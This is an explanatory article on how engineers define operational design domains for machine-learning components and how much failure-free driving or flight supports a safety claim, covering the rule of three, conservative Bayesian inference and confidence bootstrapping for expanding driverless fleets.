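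Suppose a road crew has sealed a long crack beside the lane marking with shiny tar. A driver would usually tell the two apart, but a network trained on few such repairs might classify the crack as the edge of the lane. The car is still inside its ODD because the road is a dry, marked highway in daylight. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow the car's estimated position in its lane to be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. Their figures imply about 100 frames per second, so the car would travel roughly 44 metres in that time. A sealed crack longer than that could be enough to violate the requirement.

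Such an error would also recur, since every car with the same network might misread the same crack in similar light. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that such systematic failures can persist with certainty until someone removes the cause, and that probabilistic guarantees alone cannot deal with them.

One could argue that the written ODD is meant to set the scope of the safety claim, not to predict every error within it. The misread crack would then be an ordinary failure that testing inside the domain should reveal. That argument is fair if the tests include enough dry roads with sealed cracks. But engineers who choose difficult tests from a list of conditions that trouble human drivers will concentrate on fog, rain and darkness. Ryan and McDermid warn that this can create false confidence.

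Later work supports their premise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors that people and vision models make on degraded images. Some models agreed with people quite closely, but none as closely as people agreed with one another. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the data limits that matter to its learned component.

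Ryan and McDermid propose to "interrogate" the trained model to find out where it works, then use the results to decide which gaps need a safeguard. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it, since retraining could open other gaps. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal patterns into conditions that a safety engineer can use. "Sealed cracks" is easy to put into words once someone has found the problem, but some weaknesses may have no simple description, and nobody could add those to an ODD.

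### Drawing the boundary from data

Other researchers try to narrow the gap by defining the domain in terms of the data a component receives. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) does this for aircraft, where many of the relevant conditions are measurable quantities.

In one example, a learned component helps during take-off. Its intended domain runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound). The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the trained model to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software must then keep any lower altitude reading from reaching the model. A description such as "normal take-off conditions" would have hidden this gap in the data.

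Experience may also show that the intended domain was wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a component meant for them would need a limit above that speed. This kind of error is fairly easy to find because a reading of Mach 0.5 falls outside the stated range.

A missing attribute is much harder to find. Kaakai and colleagues suppose that the developers recorded altitude and speed but not air temperature. The Mach number for a given airspeed depends on temperature, so a model trained in one climate can give the wrong response in another. An aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, for example, gets a response suited to Mach 0.225. Its altitude and speed are within the permitted range, so a monitor that checks them raises no alarm. Kaakai and colleagues point out that the monitor could detect the problem only if the developers had already included temperature in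 the domain. A check on the model's output might catch an extreme response, but the main defence is to identify the right attributes during development.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and calculate the boundary from recorded operation. Their method treats each recorded state as the centre of a small region. A new state *x* gets a score *α*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded state *i*, and the method combines the scores as follows:

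*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*))

If a new state scores 0.6 for one recorded state, 0.5 for another and zero for the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developer chooses what share of valid states the method may wrongly exclude, then uses recorded data held back for the purpose to set the threshold accordingly.

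Christensen and colleagues tested the method on preliminary versions of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude about 10 per cent of valid recorded states, it accepted only 59 per cent of the test states in the vertical system's domain and 46 per cent of those in the horizontal system's. The recorded data included no states from large parts of either domain.

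This caution helps when the domain has a gap inside it. A simpler method draws a surface around all the data, so it also encloses any hole in the middle. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's domain, the simpler method wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points from that region. Their own method accepted 4 per cent, and less than 1 per cent once they supplied examples of the excluded states.

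The resulting boundary shows where a system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. If a fleet regularly drove too fast past a school, a domain calculated from its records would include that behaviour. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that developers must establish safety within the domain separately. The method also depends on the chosen attributes, so it would not reveal that someone had forgotten to include air temperature. They avoided using a neural network to draw the boundary, partly because the network would need its own safety argument and ODD.

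### How often each condition occurs

Their method also ignores how often the system visited each state. After it removes duplicates, a state that the system met once shapes the boundary as much as one that it met 10,000 times. A conventional ODD has the same limitation, because it lists which conditions are allowed and not how common they are. This matters because a failure rate is an average over conditions:

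*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r*ᵢ is the failure rate under condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of driving done under it. Suppose a vehicle fails 20 times per million miles on rainy nights and once per million miles otherwise. In a town where rainy nights make up 10 per cent of the driving, it fails 2.9 times per million miles. In a town where they make up 30 per cent, it fails 6.7 times. The vehicle and its ODD are the same in both towns, but the failure rate is more than twice as high in the second.

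Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, sketched a specification that gave each combination of weather and time of day a share of operation and its own accuracy target. In their example, fine days made up 40 per cent of operation and rainy nights 10 per cent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly argues that engineers setting requirements need to know how the inputs are distributed as well as which ones are possible.

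Wiesbrock shows how the mix of test cases can change a test result. Suppose a program correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 per cent. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Reweighting the results of either test to that ratio would have given the same figure.

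Wiesbrock therefore proposes to attach a probability to every combination in an ODD. Engineers would enter how often each value occurs on its own, such as the share of days with snow, and describe the links between attributes, such as the absence of snow in hot weather. An algorithm would then calculate a joint distribution that fits both, so engineers would not have to estimate thousands of probabilities by hand. Testers could draw representative cases from this distribution.

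A representative average can still hide a much higher failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the train roughly meets its target on average, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the train should have to meet the target for each group separately.

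The probabilities are only as accurate as the information behind them. In the railway example, Wiesbrock assumes that signals are evenly spread along the track and ignores that drivers usually slow down near a crossing. The method has not yet had an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system. It also works best if engineers keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is about the same throughout each category, which Wiesbrock concedes is hardly possible to do systematically. In the sealed-crack example, "dry, marked highway in daylight" looks like one category to an engineer, but the lane detector may work almost perfectly on most of it and fail every time on one stretch.

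### Systems with no domain fixed in advance

The developer of a driverless car can choose the roads and weather it will operate in before training the pedestrian detector. A company that makes a general-purpose AI model usually releases it without knowing what people will use it for, which may range from getting help with a poem to asking about chest pain.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of a model without a defined domain are intractable to evaluate because it has too many possible applications. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. A developer should likewise assess the risks of each intended use of a model separately.

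Khlaaf proposes a version of the operational design domain for AI in general. An assessor considers the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. For a program that classifies skin cancer, the assessor might ask whether the training data include enough images of darker skin. If they don't, the program may miss cancers in patients with darker skin.

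This is a useful way to look for hazards, but it doesn't produce limits like those of a road vehicle. A car can check its speed against a maximum. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a question about a drug overdose comes from a nursing student or from someone in danger, though the right response may depend on it.

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can narrow the range of uses. A hospital, for instance, might restrict the model to summarising referral letters. It could then define a domain for that product and test the model within it. However, the letters would still contain free text, which is much harder to describe with a list of attributes and ranges than a road is. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so even a well-defined use would not yet have an estimated failure rate.

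## How much failure-free driving a safety claim needs

A short calculation shows how strong a safety claim a clean driving record can support.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability *p* in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. It completes one mile without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is almost exactly exp(−*pn*).

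A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below *p* has to drive far enough that a vehicle with rate *p* would very probably have failed by then. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, which means that such a vehicle would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

exp(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

A claim of fewer than one failure per million miles therefore requires the vehicle to drive about three million miles without a failure. By the same rule, the Jacksonville shuttle service's 61,000 miles without an incident caused by its driving system support at most a claim of fewer than one such incident per 20,000 miles.

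*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the study came out. Fleets have since grown enough to reach such totals, but they drive those miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence comes after the decision to launch.

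The 95 per cent describes how hard the test is for an unsafe vehicle to pass, not the probability that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver. A vehicle exactly as safe as the average driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have a 5 per cent chance of passing with none. Safer vehicles can fail too. One with half the human death rate would pass 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74 per cent of the time.

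### When the record includes failures

A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. Meeting the same 95 per cent standard takes about 435 million miles if one person dies during the test and about 580 million if two people die. A developer can't know the required mileage in advance because it depends on how many deaths occur.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate, not just to show that the rate is below a limit. The relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, therefore takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

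Showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers can take even longer. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the vehicle's lower rate, the distance is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80 per cent. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a large one. A vehicle with 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, and one with 5 per cent fewer would need 215 billion.

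Commoner events are much easier to measure, as Kalra and Paddock found.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

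Death rates can be inferred from crash rates only if the vehicle's crashes are as severe as those of human drivers. A vehicle that rarely has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while travelling fast could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, are even more common, but they are an even poorer substitute. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and that some dangerous moments pass without the driver or the software noticing. As the software improves, disengagements could also fall partly because drivers pay less attention and miss more dangers. If regulators judged a company by its number of disengagements, the company would also have an incentive to discourage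 takeovers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Designers of civil aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that this target is reasonable. At that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official target excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets that engineers applied to everything else.

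By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for *t* hours without failure. The observer should then give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure, and so would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of a billion more.

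In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this target would average ten billion hours between failures. Even a single failure, which is too few for a good estimate, would take about 1.14 million years to observe on one test computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

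Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In the test records of a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Between those two failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

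Testing can reach such targets for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 months. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time, and the same would be true for a car that has to interpret a constant stream of camera images.

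Looking back at the 1993 argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected some readers' view that the argument had set a fixed limit. For example, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then became whether the test equipment was right. They also objected to people who used the argument to defend certification without numbers. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, they wrote, someone should openly decide either to accept a weaker target or not to deploy the system.

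### Adding what engineers know beforehand

All these calculations leave out what engineers learned about a system while building it. In a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini argued that an assessor has to include this knowledge because operational testing alone cannot give enough confidence. The standard way to do so is Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a prior (a probability distribution over the possible failure rates) and updates it with the driving record.

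Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, however. If they choose one because it is mathematically convenient, they claim to know more than they do. That choice can largely determine the answer when the record contains few or no failures, though it would hardly matter if there were many.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence can support, then works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues applied it as follows:

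1. The assessor states a prior confidence *θ* that the vehicle meets an engineering goal *ε*. In their main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate.
2. The assessor also sets a floor, here one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre or engine failure.
3. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver.
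4. If the record is clean, this worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability *θ* the vehicle only just meets the goal, and otherwise its death rate is just above the human rate *p*. A vehicle that narrowly misses the target is the most pessimistic kind of bad vehicle to assume, because it is the one most likely to produce a clean record.
5. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence *c* after *n* miles without a death:

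*c* = *θ* exp(−*εn*) / [*θ* exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*pn*)]

Solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

With *θ* at 90 per cent and *c* at 95 per cent, the required failure-free distance is about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the two figures use different kinds of confidence. Kalra and Paddock's describes how often an unsafe vehicle would pass the test, while the Bayesian kind is the probability that this vehicle is safe enough, given the assessor's prior beliefs and the driving record.

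Of 100 hypothetical vehicle designs, 90 only just meet the goal and ten are slightly worse than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, about 89 of the good designs and five of the bad ones would still have clean records. An assessor could be 95 per cent sure that any one of those 94 designs was good, but would already have been 90 per cent sure before testing. The test would have exposed only half of the bad designs.

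The formula shows how much the distance depends on that starting point.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 80 per cent | 144 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

The required distance depends much less on the factor of 100 than on the 90 per cent. Lowering the goal to ten times safer than human drivers would raise the distance only from 69 million miles to 76 million. A developer therefore gains much more from giving good reasons to believe a modest promise than from promising an extremely safe vehicle. If the assessor has given no reason to believe a claim stronger than the goal, no amount of failure-free driving can support one.

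Under the formula for one death, a single death raises the total distance required from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now assumes that a vehicle meeting the goal would be almost perfect, with only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death early in testing is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet the goal. An assessor who could justify a higher floor on the death rate would need fewer miles, but a developer would still need a great many to justify the view that a fatal crash was bad luck.

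CBI is more practical where failures matter less, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of farm or factory vehicles in restricted areas. Suppose the goal is one failure per 10,000 miles and the claim is one per 1,000. With 90 per cent prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

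To use the 69-million-mile figure, a developer has to justify being 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver, which is a very strong claim for a vehicle that depends on a learned component.

The developer's record with earlier products is one possible source of evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. But "success" here means a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers, and by the rule of three, showing that for just one vehicle would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. The earlier projects would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two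 software projects are.

Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about a safety monitor, a simple subsystem that can stop the vehicle safely when the learned software fails. Engineers can check the monitor by conventional methods, as they can with the shuttle's emergency stop. Experience with similar monitors could indicate how often such checks miss a fault. This is the most promising of the sources they discuss because nobody has to verify the neural network itself.

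Strigini warned that even a simple monitor might not be perfect, and that perfection becomes less likely as the surroundings become more complex. The monitor's value also depends on which dangerous situations the main software gets the vehicle into. A monitor that stops the car for any large object ahead would help if the pedestrian detector missed someone in the road, but it would help less if the software pulled out in front of a fast car coming from the side.

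Failure-free simulation can also add to prior confidence, to the extent that the simulated streets resemble real ones. Formal proofs about the network might add some too, but there is no specification of a pedestrian to base them on, as the first section explained.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, concluded that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem". The figure of 69 million miles therefore shows how much such a belief would help, and a developer who quotes it without evidence for the 90 per cent has assumed most of the conclusion. Strigini proposed the easier question of how likely the vehicle is to complete a limited period of future operation, called the confidence horizon, without a mishap.

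### What a coarse failure record can hide

CBI is conservative only for the question and evidence the assessor gives it. Zhao and colleagues showed that the worst prior for one safety measure can give optimistic results for another. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with records that count failures but don't describe them.

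The example is a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow the main software's planned manoeuvre or intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A detailed record counts each type of failure separately, while a coarse one gives only the total.

The assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 of every 10 billion decisions, and wants 95 per cent confidence in a slightly weaker claim. The assessor also assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the monitor never fails, both records give the same result, because there are no failures to describe.

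Suppose the monitor then makes one wrong decision after about 900 billion correct ones. The assessor's confidence drops. Under CBI, restoring it takes roughly 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse record and about 10 trillion with the detailed record, around 1,000 times as many. At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would need more than 30,000 years to make 10 trillion.

The gap arises because the type of failure can be evidence of whether the monitor meets its target. Suppose the monitor allowed a dangerous manoeuvre. The assessor's beliefs don't rule out that a monitor that meets its target would almost never make this mistake, even if it sometimes braked unnecessarily. If so, the mistake is strong evidence that this monitor doesn't meet its target. The coarse record omits this evidence because it doesn't distinguish between the two types of failure.

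If the assessor can set a floor only for the total and not for each type of failure, worst-case confidence falls to zero after one failure of known type, and no amount of later success restores it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out the worst explanation, so a monitor with one known failure may still be safe. Developers therefore need evidence about how often each type of failure occurs, as well as a target for the total.

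Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors with only coarse records calculate the result for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest one. This keeps the analysis conservative, though it may leave the developer with very little to claim.

Recording the type can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been a crash otherwise, usually by simulating what the vehicle and other road users would have done. Salako and Muhammad assume these judgements are correct. They also chose their targets for illustration and did not link them to crashes per mile, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply directly to a real fleet.

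### Constant, representative and independent miles

The rule of three, Kalra and Paddock's figures and the 69-million-mile result all assume that the failure rate stays constant, that the test miles represent future driving, and that a failure in one mile doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a vehicle on public roads, but some violations distort the results more than others.

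Testing in unrepresentative conditions is probably the most serious problem, because driving more miles in the same conditions doesn't correct it. The vehicle in the previous section's example failed far more often on rainy nights. If its developer tested it only in other conditions, the estimated failure rate would be about one per million miles, while the true rate in the rainier of the two towns was 6.7 per million. Ten million more miles of the same testing would make the developer more confident in the estimate but bring it no closer to that town's true rate.

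A change in the failure rate can do as much harm. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and retraining a network carries a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a good safety monitor might keep the vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new software also changes which failures the monitor has to catch. A later section analyzes how much the miles driven before an update still count as evidence after it.

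Dependence between miles usually means the record contains less evidence than its length suggests. If a shuttle's software handles a row of parked cars correctly once, it will probably do so again, so a thousand passes by the same cars provide much less evidence than a thousand separate tests. A developer can reduce this problem by testing on more varied roads, which would also make the miles more representative.

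When outcomes are strongly dependent, more failure-free miles can even reduce confidence in a safety claim. Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis for an assessor who was not certain that the monitor's decisions were independent. As the number of correct decisions grew, worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. We would expect a very long run of correct decisions from a good monitor, but also from a bad one that has met only easy conditions. The more certain the assessor was of independence at the start, the longer the results agreed with those of the simpler analysis, which assumed independence.

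## Expanding a fleet in stages on the strength of its record

Developers usually put a few vehicles on the road and add more if nothing goes wrong, rather than wait for the hundreds of millions of miles that a strong claim about deaths would take. Waymo, for example, opened its Dallas service to the public after 150,000 people had tried it, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* describes the usual sequence. A developer learns what it can from simulation, closed tracks and road tests with safety drivers, then runs some cars without drivers on a trial basis. If incidents suggest that the cars miss the safety goal, the developer withdraws them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes that regulators let a fleet grow only when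 the operator performs strongly on critical safety measures.

Intuition is a poor guide to how fast such a fleet should grow. After 1,000 kilometres without an accident, it's hard to judge whether 90 per cent confidence is justified for another 100 accident-free kilometres or another 1,000. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to calculate this. It calls the practice "confidence bootstrapping", because a little confidence justifies a little driving, which, if it passes without accidents, adds confidence and justifies more.

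### A claim about a limited future

Bishop and colleagues estimate how likely a fleet is to complete a limited amount of future driving without a mishap, rather than the vehicle's lifetime failure rate. A developer might claim a 90 per cent probability that its cars' self-driving functions will cause no accident in the next year. A regulator could use that figure to decide whether to authorise that year's driving, and an insurer could use it to set a premium. The confidence horizon is the amount of future driving for which the fleet's record supports the chosen probability.

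A "mishap" here is an event that the driving system causes, so the claim doesn't cover burst tyres or reckless driving by other people. Ideally, developers would count every error that could have led to an accident, but they may have to count only serious accidents because those reliably appear in the logs.

### The worst case after a clean record

The calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the previous section, and needs only one prior belief, the assessor's probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault and so would never cause a mishap. Otherwise, the system has some unknown probability *q* of causing a mishap on each trip.

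1. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system completes the past period without a mishap. For a period of *T* trips, *x* = (1 − *q*)ᵀ.
2. Let *r* be the ratio of future operation to past operation. A faulty system gets through both periods with probability *x*¹⁺ʳ.
3. A system without a fault always gets through. The overall chance of a clean past is therefore *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*, and the chance of a clean past and future is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*¹⁺ʳ.
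4. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a clean future after a clean past is

*C* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*¹⁺ʳ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

5. Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes *C* smallest. Spreading the belief over several possible values of *x* would give a weighted average of the corresponding values of *C*, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

With *P* = 0.9 and *r* = 5, *C* has its minimum, about 0.94, when *x* is close to 0.7. Out of 100 designs, 90 would have no dangerous fault and ten would have a fault of this worst kind. About 97 would complete the past period without a mishap, including seven of the faulty ones. The next period is five times as long, and only about one of those seven would complete it without a mishap. So about 91 of the 97 designs, or 94 per cent, would have no mishap in the next period.

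More severe faults and milder ones would both weaken the prediction less. More severe faults would probably have caused a mishap already, and milder ones would probably cause none in the next period either.

Without any driving record, the assessor could guarantee only 90 per cent confidence, since a faulty system might fail on its first trip. The clean record therefore adds four percentage points. If *P* is zero, as it is when a developer has no evidence except miles driven, the guaranteed confidence is also zero, however far the fleet has driven.

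The table shows the prior confidence *P* that an assessor needs.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90 per cent confidence of no mishap | For 95 per cent | For 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure of the design can still be 95 per cent confident about an extension a fifth as long as the driving so far. If the future driving is 100 times as long as the past driving, almost all the confidence has to come from the prior, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge when they write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air".

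They also give reasons to be modest about *P*. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had developed and checked both at great expense.

### How growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is an amount of driving, so a larger fleet uses it up sooner. If the fleet stays the same size and the horizon is five times the past driving, two clean months support another ten, which is enough to finish a one-year pilot.

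Now suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and they all drive the same amount. The size of the fleet is proportional to the time *t* since production began, so the total driving is proportional to *t*². If the horizon is *k* times the past driving and lasts for a further time *h*, then

(*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², so *h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*

For *k* = 5, *h* is about 1.45*t*, so a clean first year supports about 17 more months instead of five years. This holds for any factory production rate, as long as the rate stays constant.

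If a company's total mileage doubles every six months, the calendar horizon never lengthens. Reaching six times the past mileage takes about 2.6 doublings, or 15 and a half months, whether the company has had one clean year or ten.

A sudden increase in production also shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a factory has supplied vehicles for five years without a mishap, which gives a horizon of 7.2 years. Opening an identical second factory would cut it to 5.8 years. A fourfold increase in production would cut it to 4.5 years, and the fleet would need about three more years without a mishap to regain the lost horizon. If managers know that production will rise, they should allow for this before the new factory opens.

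A developer can use the same calculation to plan a launch. Bishop and colleagues imagine five pilot vehicles that run for two years, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With *k* = 5, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the factory then delivers ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Delivering three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. The slower start gives the developer more time to notice a problem and stop production.

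### A truck in a mine and a car on any road

How much of this is useful depends heavily on the vehicle. Bishop and colleagues place at one extreme a few machines that do a well-understood job in a protected setting, such as heavy trucks in an open-cast mine or a self-moving crane in a factory. The other extreme is a car that is sold to millions of people and drives itself on any public road.

In the mine, an assessor may be able to defend a high value of *P*. The trucks could have a safety monitor that detects fixed obstacles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and brakes if the truck approaches one too fast. That function is simple in principle, so engineers can check it thoroughly, though they may still have misunderstood a hazard. The operator has little reason to change critical software that works, the tasks stay much the same from year to year, and the fleet's size is fixed.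 With *k* = 5, five clean years would support the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

Few people would believe that a mass-market car has no dangerous fault, because its main software relies on machine learning and a monitor simple enough to verify can't handle everything that happens in traffic. The manufacturer also can't make the car stop at every doubtful moment, because the car has to deliver passengers in a reasonable time.

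For such a car, the assessor can replace "no dangerous fault" with "a very low accident rate". Bishop and colleagues suppose that simulation, track tests and other evidence give 80 per cent confidence in a rate of at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. The assessor wants 90 per cent confidence that the test period will pass without a mishap, so the table gives a horizon of three times the past driving. The developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no mishaps, the fleet will then have completed 13 vehicle-months and have a horizon of 39, which would last the nine cars just over four months.

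This shortcut works only while the accepted accident rate adds almost nothing to the risk. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, a fleet that only just met the stated rate would have a 1 per cent chance of at least one accident over 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres. Over 10,000 vehicle-months, the chance would be 63 per cent. A commercial fleet of several thousand cars would drive that far within a few months.

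An exact calculation would remain valid for longer, but because it is a worst-case method, it would always treat the car as no better than the original bound. If the assessor began with a bound of one mishap per thousand trips, the prediction would still assume that rate after a billion trips without a mishap. To improve the prediction, the developer would need separate evidence for a tighter bound, perhaps from further simulation or verification.

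The assumption that the future resembles the past also fails for the mass-market car, because its manufacturer keeps updating the software and extending the area where it drives. Even without these changes, a small pilot may be unrepresentative because one test car can't cover every region where the later fleet will drive.

### What one mishap does to the claim

A single mishap caused by the driving system proves that the system has a dangerous fault. The belief the calculation relied on is then false, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. This is the right result for a truck that should never cause an accident in its working life.

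Suppose the target for a self-driving car is one serious accident per 100 million kilometres. A car that exactly met this target would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident that early would be strong evidence that the car falls short of the target.

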